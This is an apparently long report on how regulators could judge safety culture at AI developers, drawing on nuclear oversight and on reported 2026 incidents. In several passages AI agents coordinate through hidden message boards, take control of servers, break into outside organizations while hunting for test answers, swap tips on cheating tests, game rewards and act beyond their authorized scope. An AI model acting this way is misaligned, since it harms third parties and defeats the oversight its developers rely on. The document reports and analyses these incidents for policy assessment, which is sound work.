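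A regulator comparing figures for computing power should check what each is a percentage of. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's total computing power goes to alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. If the monitored work used a tenth of a company's computing power, monitoring it at the 20% rate would take only 2% of the total.

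Pay and promotion decisions are hard to stage for an assessor, but they are also hard to interpret. Suppose that 12 people at Larkfield, the invented AI developer, have objected to a launch on safety grounds in the past three years. Three of them have since been promoted, compared with 40% of colleagues at the same level. The lower rate may be punishment for speaking up, but even if each objector had a 40% chance of promotion, three or fewer of the 12 would be promoted about 23% of the time. An assessor would have to read the appraisals and ask the managers for their reasons.

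### OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of their failures in 2026, though each company chose what to include.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The agents were looking for the answers to the test.

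OpenAI states in its technical report that in late May an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board on a shared server and that agents had reached the internet without permission. According to the report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

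The server failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened its settings, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents had a new message board by 8 July and began breaking into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident had not understood that the message board existed or why it mattered, although two groups of their colleagues had already seen it.

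One can sympathize with the people on call, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, and OpenAI knew of no earlier case of agents working together to attack anyone without authorization. Responders acted the same day they found that agents controlled the server, and OpenAI told the server software's developer about the flaw the next day.

But OpenAI misread its warning signs much as the inspectors at Davis-Besse did. It restarted the tests within two days without understanding what the agents had been doing together. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that staff weren't sure in July who had that authority.

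Messages from 27 June and from 5 to 7 July would help an assessor choose between these readings, because they might show whether anyone argued for stopping, who approved the restart, and whether a launch depended on the results. The problem was cultural if the responders wanted to stop the test but were afraid of delaying a launch, whereas they made an understandable mistake if nobody had told them what should trigger a shutdown.

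The outside review could not settle this. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The tests resumed on 7 July, so that period excluded the sighting in May, the advice on 27 June and the decision to restart.

### How quickly OpenAI told outsiders

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI agents were likely involved in the breach, the same day it made the connection, and told the public on 21 July. This was quick, but OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its role quiet for long, because Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

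OpenAI took longer to report an incident that fewer outsiders knew about. On 18 June, one of its models accessed non-public statistics in a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The delay was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI learned of the access.

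Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to the Australian inquiry in October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and that staff had treated the matter as a technical one and looked for a technical contact.

Another case became public only because outsiders found it. From May, agents made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German wiki, where they exchanged tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI confirmed this in September after Reuters reported it. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said the wiki activity looked like misbehaviour it had already described in its research, whereas the Hugging Face breach went through the normal process for security incidents.

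Three incidents are too few to establish that OpenAI discloses promptly only when it has no choice, though a critic could draw that conclusion. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This counts against the critic's conclusion, because it means the company volunteered damaging information, though late.

By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents. A regulator could test the critic's theory by checking whether OpenAI was consistently slower to notify those that were unlikely to find out for themselves. If it was, the theory would look much stronger. The regulator would need the date an OpenAI employee first recognized each incident and the date the organization heard about it.

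The European Commission already has one useful piece of evidence, the date when OpenAI reported the wiki incident to it. The Commission has confirmed that it received the report but would not say when, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. An early report would suggest that OpenAI was open with its regulator while staying quiet in public. A late report may not have broken any rule. Nolan cites the AI Act's 15-day deadline for serious incidents, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, reports that the deadlines in the EU code don't cover this kind of event.

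The number of incidents can also overstate how often OpenAI repeated the same failing. Many came to light after the Hugging Face breach in July, but the Medicare and wiki incidents had begun before it, and OpenAI found the Medicare one because it was searching its old records. An assessor who wants to know whether the company learned from the breach should count only incidents that happened afterwards. An incident in New South Wales seems to qualify. OpenAI reported it to the state government within 48 hours, which is much better than its delay over Medicare, though that delay was a national scandal by then.

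### The pauses and the shelved release

Pauses in development are better evidence than promises because they cost money and delay work. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped some of its research and paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

OpenAI again paused training of its latest models on 25 September, hours after disclosing incidents involving federal websites (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026). It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope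 in internal tests.

On a generous view, OpenAI made a considerable sacrifice to put safety ahead of its schedule. The shelved release is the best evidence for this because OpenAI acted on its own test results, apparently before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes an earlier occasion when the company withdrew staff access to a model after seeing new kinds of failure, then restored limited access with more monitoring.

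Less generously, both training pauses followed bad publicity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the July breach. Carrying on as before would therefore have been risky in court as well. In September, OpenAI also went ahead with its earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, even though its own tests had found that the model's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's. OpenAI had just expanded the monitoring that relies partly on that reasoning.

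An assessor judging the shelved release would need to know whether OpenAI set the standard before it saw the test results. The assessor should also ask who argued for releasing the model anyway and how much revenue the company expected to lose by shelving it. The records on GPT-6 Astra are just as important because they would show how managers weighed a safety concern when they decided to go ahead.

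### Anthropic's breaches and its changes

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, noted that the earliest breach happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

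Anthropic deserves some credit for auditing test runs (141,006 of them, according to The Next Web) when nobody had accused it of anything, and for disclosing what it found within a week. The congressman's office thought Anthropic's own systems might never have caught the breaches, which seems fair, since the company had reviewed only a sample of most test transcripts. To decide how much credit is due, an assessor could check whether anyone had earlier proposed reviewing all the transcripts. If staff had asked for that in the spring and managers had refused, Anthropic would deserve much less credit for the July audit.

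Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company paused external hacking tests, briefly paused internal ones, and paused its riskier training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. The company also built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person, and asked its testing partners to check that every environment is sealed before a test begins.

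Like OpenAI's pauses, these changes came after the damage, and any company might have made them to protect its reputation. Some of the measures Anthropic took earlier in the year are more revealing. In February it discarded three days of training because a model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features.

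Anthropic did this work before the July scandal, so it could not have been a response to it. But Anthropic described the work only afterwards, in a post about its own failures, and it could also have wanted better security to protect its trade secrets. The April effort did not cover outside tests, where the breaches happened. Project plans from the spring would show what managers hoped to achieve and whether anyone had pointed out this gap.

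Anthropic also admits that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. A regulator who saw only the register of warnings would have thought they had been properly closed. The reviewers may have been rushed, because the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, but they may also have been right most of the time. An assessor could reopen a random sample of dismissed warnings and check whether reviewers made mistakes more often in the busiest weeks.

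A separate failing may have a similar cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this in its own risk report. But in this case, as in the breaches, it had protected the models its customers use better than those used by contractors or testing partners. An NRC inspector who found two failings with the same cause would start looking for a theme.

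OpenAI had the same weakness. It had not extended its customers' safeguards to all its internal tests, and it has reported further incidents in tests that outside partners ran. A failing that rivals share may reflect how little the whole field knew, so it is weaker evidence about either company's culture.

### Staff testimony and exit agreements

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Leike knew the company well, but he had lost an argument over resources and soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. His complaint about computing power is the most useful part for a regulator because a regulator could check it. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by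 then to this research, and usage logs would show how much the team received.

The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company released former staff from the promise within days, but only after a journalist had exposed it. Earlier drafts and emails would show who wanted the clause and why. A threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out, so a regulator can't take the silence of people who left before May 2024 as a sign that they were satisfied.

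In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They asked companies not to use agreements to prevent criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other channels had failed. State whistleblower laws have since provided some of this protection. The letter described no specific incident, so an assessor has little to check. But six of the 13 signed anonymously, which suggests that they feared the consequences of being named.

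More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another letter in July 2026. Anthropic describes it as a call for greater coordination on the pace of AI development, and says that many of its staff and some of its senior leaders signed. The signatories wanted companies and governments to act together, and someone who trusts their own employer could still want that, so a regulator should not count each signature as a complaint about safety culture. Where senior leaders had signed, signing took little courage and may have pleased a manager. The share of staff who signed at each company, and in each team, would be more informative than the total.

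The most serious recent testimony comes from four anonymous people, who told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more widely at what its agents had been doing but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries the Reuters report, also quotes OpenAI's denial that its lawyers discouraged the investigation. In Nolan's version, executives also pressed staff to keep quiet, but that claim does not appear in the text NDTV published. A regulator with legal powers could resolve much of this by interviewing the investigators privately and reading their requests to widen the inquiry and the replies.

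### Selection and hindsight

Employees who resign in protest or talk to reporters are not typical. They may care more about safety than their colleagues, know more about a particular problem, or have been treated worse. Those who stay have salaries and shares to protect. An assessor can reduce this bias by choosing interviewees at random, as the NRC does in Column 4, and by contacting everyone who left a safety team in a given year.

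Published failures can also be a misleading basis for comparing companies. OpenAI and Anthropic attract scrutiny partly because they have published a lot about their failures. A rival that has reported no breaches may have safer models, or it may never have searched its records. A regulator could ask every developer to carry out the same search and report both how many test runs it examined and how many incidents it found.

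Hindsight makes the warnings at OpenAI look clearer than they were. On 26 August the company wrote in a technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post that they "should have". "Should have" is fair only if a careful person would have stopped the test without knowing what happened next. Suppose the on-call staff had dealt with ten equally worrying alerts in June, and only one was related to the later breach. A rule that would have stopped the test on 27 June would also have caused nine unnecessary stops. That might be acceptable, but the staff who kept the test running would not look reckless.

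An assessor could judge OpenAI's decision not to stop the test on 27 June by showing experienced responders from outside the company all the alerts from that month, including the harmless ones, without revealing which came before the breach. If most of them would have stopped the test that day, the decision was poor by the standards of the time. The assessor should also study some launches and tests that ended well, because a company can make a reckless decision and be lucky.

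## Assessing companies that grow and reorganize quickly

Records of past decisions are hard to fake, but at a fast-growing company they may describe managers who have left and teams that no longer exist. This is the basis of an argument against relying on culture assessments at AI developers:

1. An assessment describes a company at one time.
2. A regulator takes months to act on it.
3. AI developers change a great deal within those months.
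4. The regulator may therefore act on a judgement that is no longer true.

A regulator relying on an outdated assessment might trust a company whose careful staff have since left, or penalize one that has already replaced the managers who caused its problems.

### How old the evidence is, and how long action takes

A staff survey describes a company at one time, while other methods, such as the Dutch central bank's study of a past decision, cover longer periods. At a fast-growing company, though, some of the evidence from a longer period describes a different organization. Citing the company's stock market filing, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and 30 September 2026. If an assessor studied three years of promotions there, some of the decisions would date from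 when the company was less than a fifth of its present size. The assessor can reduce the problem by dating each piece of evidence and checking whether the managers involved still have the same jobs.

Regulators are often slow. The NRC normally needs about two years of similar findings before it opens a cross-cutting issue. The panel that examined Commonwealth Bank took nearly seven months, and the bank took more than three years to finish the remedial work.

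But a regulator can act much faster when it only wants to stop something. A regulator with the NRC's power to order a shutdown could halt an AI launch within days of a worrying interview. Even a long programme of remedial work gives the regulator repeated chances to notice that its original diagnosis no longer fits. An outdated assessment is most dangerous when nobody rechecks it, for instance when a regulator uses last year's favourable report to decide that a company needs less attention this year.

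### How many of the staff were there last time

Suppose an assessor studies Larkfield, the invented AI developer, when it has 1,000 employees. Over the next year, 100 of them leave and headcount doubles to 2,000. Only 900 of the 2,000, or 45%, worked there during the assessment.

If headcount grows by a fraction *g* in a year and a fraction *d* of the original staff leave, the share of current staff who were there at the start is (1 − *d*) / (1 + *g*). At Larkfield's rates, that share would be 67% after six months and 20% after two years. At a power station with a steady headcount, where one employee in 20 leaves each year, it would be 90% after two years.

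Larkfield's growth is realistic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Estimates for the end of 2025 range from roughly 2,300 (Observer, *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout*, 2026) to 3,000 (Shibu, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, 2025). Even if nobody left, only 43% to 57% of the September staff had been there nine months earlier. OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify (The Indian Express, *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*).

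The table applies the formula to the staff who build the models. The growth rates for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are annual averages since 2022. The data company Zeki compiled them from public information for Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Meta's rate is an estimate based on Zeki's finding that Meta hired three people for each one who left in 2025. The departure rates are derived from the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the same company two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives this share as 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

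| Company | Growth per year | Staff leaving per year | Share who were there a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 11% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 18% | 42% |
| Meta | 40% | 20% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 12% | 70% |

These are rough estimates, because the two sources cover different groups of staff and the departure rates are several years old. DeepMind's departure rate has probably risen, since it hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. Still, an assessment at DeepMind would probably stay current for much longer than one at Anthropic, so a regulator doesn't need to assess both on the same timetable.

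### Reorganized safety teams and departing leaders

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and that it was merging safety and research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). An assessor would want to know about this because the merger could give safety staff more influence over how researchers train models, or it could make it easier for research deadlines to override them. The EU's code of practice calls for an executive who monitors systemic risk and does not also run research, so the European Commission could reasonably ask who now does that job.

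The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had that same month disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A regulator who had assessed the team in the spring would have had to check whether it still existed before assessing it again.

Senior people have left too. In August OpenAI lost its chief revenue officer after about eight months, and Brad Lightcap, its long-serving former chief operating officer, also left, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026). In the same month Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other prominent researchers to launch a start-up. Of the 14 people who wrote Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama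 model, only three were still at the company by 2025. At xAI, all 11 of Elon Musk's co-founders had left by April 2026, according to TensorFeed, a small website whose figure needs better confirmation.

Anthropic also reorganized in early 2026. In January it created a unit for experimental products and moved its chief product officer there. His successor had joined only in December. Inc. Russia reports that employees with at least a year's service changed departments 50% more often in 2026 than in 2025, so the people an assessor had met would be more likely to be doing different work.

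AI developers therefore change quickly, but the number of new employees can overstate how much their culture changes, because newcomers learn from the people already there. Many newcomers also come from rivals, so they already have experience in the field and may bring good or bad habits with them. Sixty percent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

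The count can also understate the change. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Some of them stayed, but the company now wanted different work from them.

### Work done by AI agents

Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its employees for the first time in March 2026. By August they were working about six times as many hours overall and 19 times as many in research, according to a company report described in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and the company increasingly uses it to automate safety audits.

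An assessor who interviews only employees learns about the people who give the agents their tasks and check the results, but not about the agents themselves. These employees still matter most, because they decide what an agent may do and when to stop it. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's agents broke in after its staff had restarted the tests.

However, good habits help little if employees have no time to apply them. Anthropic's researchers estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their AI agents produce. A professor at Drexel University, quoted by Inc. Russia, warns that a person who checks reliable output for months gets used to finding nothing wrong. An assessor could test for this by asking how often reviewers reject an agent's work and by planting a few errors to see whether anyone catches them.

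The assessor also needs to study the agents' behaviour, which is easier in one way than studying people's. A tester can give an agent the same conflict between a deadline and a safety rule a thousand times and count the results. But those results may no longer apply once the company switches to a new model, which can change overnight how most of the work gets done. A company could also have the assessor test a more cautious version than the one its staff use, so the assessor should use the company's usage logs to choose which version to test.

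Agents may also affect how newcomers learn a company's culture. In a 2025 study of its own engineers, Anthropic found that they took questions to Claude that they used to take to colleagues, and some reported fewer opportunities for mentorship. If a newcomer asks how to raise a safety concern, Claude may summarize the policy accurately, but a colleague could also describe what happened to the last person who used it. Employees do still talk to one another, and they spent 20% more time in meetings in 2026 than a year earlier.

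### Relying on founders

The argument may overstate the problem if the people at the top stay and keep control. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders were still there in April 2026, and thezvi reports that a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. They can also choose newcomers who share their priorities. Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, according to an Axios report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. However, candidates can easily guess the right answer.

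Research on organizations offers some support for this reply. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organizations tend to keep features from the time of their founding, an effect researchers now call imprinting. In *Labor Pains* (2001), James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton found that staff turnover at young technology companies rose when leaders changed the company's basic approach to employing people. They found that turnover rose particularly among the most senior employees and that it harmed performance.

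For an assessor, this suggests that a change in the founders' approach matters more than growth alone, because it may drive out the people who remember how the company used to work. But the study was about employment practices, not safety, and the companies were far smaller than today's AI developers.

Interviewing founders regularly would take little time, since there are so few of them, but the assessor would miss the middle managers who turn priorities into deadlines. Founders can rehearse their answers, and a company can keep a founder in a prominent post after someone else has taken over the daily decisions. An assessor should therefore find out who approved the last few launches instead of relying on titles. Founders' incentives can also change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly worried that large financial rewards could make it harder to keep employees committed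 to the company's mission.

### Requiring notice before a safety function is cut

A regulator could also control organizational changes by applying a version of Britain's Licence Condition 36 to AI developers. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain in advance who would take over the head of safety's duties and how it would know if the merger was going badly. The regulator would also have known whether the preparedness team still existed. It could apply the rule without judging the company's culture, and still use the company's explanation as evidence of how the company weighs safety against other goals.

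A waiting period before organizational changes would add delay and paperwork. A company that doubles in size within a year reorganizes constantly, and a wait of 20 working days, as in Britain, could hold up improvements as well as cuts. The regulator could limit the delays by exempting additions to safety teams and letting the company make urgent changes immediately if it justifies them within a week.

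A company could evade the rule by making several small cuts, leaving posts vacant, or keeping a team's name while giving its members other work. Growing without adding reviewers would be even easier. If Larkfield keeps the same 50 model reviewers while the rest of the company doubles, it has cut nothing, but each reviewer may have twice as much to check. The rule would need to cover workload as well as posts. For example, it could require Larkfield to notify the regulator when launches or agent hours per reviewer rise by a quarter.

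### Shorter, more frequent checks

The remaining remedy is to assess more often. At Larkfield's rates, 82% of the staff at a quarterly assessment would have been there for the previous one, compared with 45% at an annual assessment. A quarterly check might involve interviewing 40 randomly chosen employees, reviewing one recent launch and tracing a few reported concerns from start to finish.

If 20% of a small sample of interviewees in March and 30% in June say they would hesitate to question a launch date, the increase could easily be due to chance. Combining four quarters would give a more precise figure, but it would be an average for the year, which can hide changes during the year. Frequent checks are therefore better for spotting a sudden change, such as a disbanded team, than for measuring a gradual one.

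Quarterly checks might not take much staff time. The NRC's 2023 review allowed about 70 hours for a culture assessment. At that rate, checking the five developers discussed here every quarter would take 1,400 hours a year, somewhat less than one person's full-time work. At the Dutch central bank's rate of about one examination per expert per year, the same checks would need a team of 20, although the bank's examinations go deeper than a quarterly check would.

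A company could prepare staff for questions that assessors ask every quarter, or postpone an unpopular decision until the assessors leave. Varying the dates and questions would make this harder, as would keeping assessors at the company permanently. METR's staff at Anthropic are the closest thing an AI developer has to permanent assessors. But people who work beside a company's employees every day may come to share their view of what is normal. The NRC misjudged the Davis-Besse plant even though it had resident inspectors there.

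A regulator could save effort by timing its checks to changes at the company. It would make a short visit when a head of safety left, teams merged or a new model took over much of the work. It would also visit when fewer than two-thirds of the current staff had been there for the last assessment. Larkfield would reach that point about every six months, and the power station about every eight years.

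## Judging culture where safe practice is not agreed

Before naming a cultural cause for a failing, an NRC inspector has to establish that there was a failing, which requires a standard to judge against. At Harbour Point, the invented plant where a technician left a valve closed, the procedure required him to open it, so an inspector would only need to ask why he skipped the step. The standard doesn't have to be a law, because the NRC also counts a licensee's failure to meet its own standards.

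AI developers have far fewer accepted safety standards than nuclear operators. Suppose managers at Larkfield, the invented AI developer, continue training a model after a worrying test. An assessor who blames their culture must first show that a careful company would have stopped. If informed people disagree about that, the finding about culture is really an opinion about AI safety.

### Two nuclear traits and a training run

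Two traits on the NRC's list, a questioning attitude and conservative decision-making, bear on such a decision. People who decide conservatively establish that an action is safe before going ahead, rather than going ahead until someone shows that it is dangerous. The table shows how both traits apply to Larkfield's team.

| What the team faces | Where the answer is clear | Where informed people disagree |
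|---|---|---|
| A monitor reports that the model tried to reach the internet | Someone investigates before calling it a false alarm | How long the run may continue in the meantime |
| The model behaves well, but seems to have known it was in a test | The team doesn't treat the result as reassuring | How often this can happen before the run should stop |
| Tests can't settle whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon | The team tells the people deciding that the results are inconclusive | Whether to treat the model as dangerous |
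| A rival is about to train a similar model | The team records whether this affected its decision | Whether it is a good reason to continue |

OpenAI has settled the first disagreement for itself. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. An inspector could easily check whether they do. But the company also allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so an agent could keep working for about an hour. Nobody has established that an hour is short enough, and a rival that allowed four hours wouldn't break any accepted rule.

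Culture is harder to judge when a safety test is inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

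Under a strict reading of conservative decision-making, a company that can't show its model is safe should stop. In that position, Anthropic added stronger safeguards and continued. A nuclear operator has less reason to hesitate before stopping, because shutting down one reactor doesn't make other reactors more dangerous. Anthropic argues that stopping while other developers continue could make AI more dangerous, and it changed its main safety policy for that reason in February 2026.

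### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic said it would pause development and release if its models reached a capability threshold before it had the matching safeguards. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), drops this pledge. Anthropic keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but some stricter measures it had promised to take alone are now recommendations for the whole industry. It also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

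Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress into one. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. A company will seldom have such good evidence about all its rivals, so these promises may never apply.

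Anthropic said it made the change because the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. It argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave another reason for it that matters more to someone assessing culture. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

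Williams and Freund worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the revision made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They thought a pause would have been a credible alarm, whereas a report admitting high risk would not get the same reaction. But they noted that the old pledge was always conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They still preferred that Anthropic retreat from the pledge honestly rather than leave in place a promise it would not keep.

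Suppose an assessor had to decide whether this showed a poor safety culture. The NRC defines a good culture as one that emphasizes safety over competing goals. A critic would say that Anthropic clearly failed this standard when it gave up a rule for stopping in response to competition. Anthropic would reply that staying among the leaders is itself a safety measure, because it lets the company do safety research and influence others. The assessor can't choose between them without a view on AI strategy, and any developer can make Anthropic's argument, sincerely or not.

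The assessor could still reach some conclusions without deciding whether pausing would have been wise. Anthropic announced the change, explained it and published the new text, which is better than leaving the pledge in place and ignoring it. The company deserves less credit for how it had presented the old pledge. Karnofsky writes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. People outside the company, and perhaps staff too, had relied on a promise that the company's managers considered open to revision.

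The assessor could also investigate the pressure that Karnofsky describes. According to Anthropic (2026), the company determined two weeks before the revision that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on that risk anyway, and the new policy dropped the threshold. An assessor could compare the evaluators' drafts with the final determination and ask them privately whether anyone had disagreed. If managers had toned down a conclusion to avoid the consequences, that would be a fault even if Anthropic is right about pausing.

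### Holding a company to its own promises

Without agreed standards, an assessor can judge a company against its own. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed several cases in which it had not fully met its policy, including a round of tests that it finished three days late. An assessor could record the delay without knowing how often a developer ought to test its models. Anthropic now plans to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed its main procedures, though not of whether those procedures kept anyone safe.

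The weakness of this approach is that the company can change the standard. After the late tests, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Its reason, that a short deadline led to rushed work, was respectable, but the same delay would no longer be a breach. A rival that had promised no tests would have had no late tests to disclose.

An assessor can also judge a developer against its spoken promises. According to thezvi, the arrangements OpenAI announced in November fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, though they may satisfy the looser White House accord. An assessor could ask OpenAI to explain the gap without deciding how much access evaluators need.

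A regulator could discourage weak promises by comparing companies' policies and requiring a written justification whenever a company weakens a commitment, as British nuclear sites must justify a reorganization. Promises made to a public authority are also harder to revise. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), by a campaign group critical of OpenAI, points out that state attorneys general obtained commitments from the company when it restructured. The group says these cover decisions such as how to test an unreleased model and how quickly to resume training after an incident. OpenAI presumably can't change these commitments on its own.

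### How a company treats objections

Whatever the right level of caution about AI, companies should record objections, report incidents and avoid punishing people who raise concerns. Assessors can therefore judge this conduct without agreement on what safe practice is.

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which draws on messages seen by The New York Times, reports that two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no further protections followed. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously.

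Experts might disagree about how much monitoring those tests needed. But if the account is accurate, the executives answered a safety question with a remark about the schedule, and nobody seems to have checked whether the monitoring was adequate. An assessor could fault them for that even if the monitoring had been adequate. The assessor would first want to see the full exchange, in case someone had looked into the complaint and the employees never heard about it.

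The case of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October is less clear. In an open letter to the company's board members and safety committees, they called on OpenAI to protect open discussion of safety and preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company replied that their safety concerns played no part in the firings. An assessor could check whether OpenAI had also dismissed people whose breaches of its rules on sensitive information had nothing to do with safety concerns. The assessor would need personnel records, but would not have to judge whether the researchers were right about monitoring.

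A company could handle every objection well and still train a dangerous model, so this evidence can't replace technical judgement. Technical disagreements can also affect what counts as good conduct. thezvi argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that a developer should count it as an incident when a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. A company that counts only successful attempts may report everything it considers an incident and still leave out most of what its critics want to know.

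### Safety cases before training

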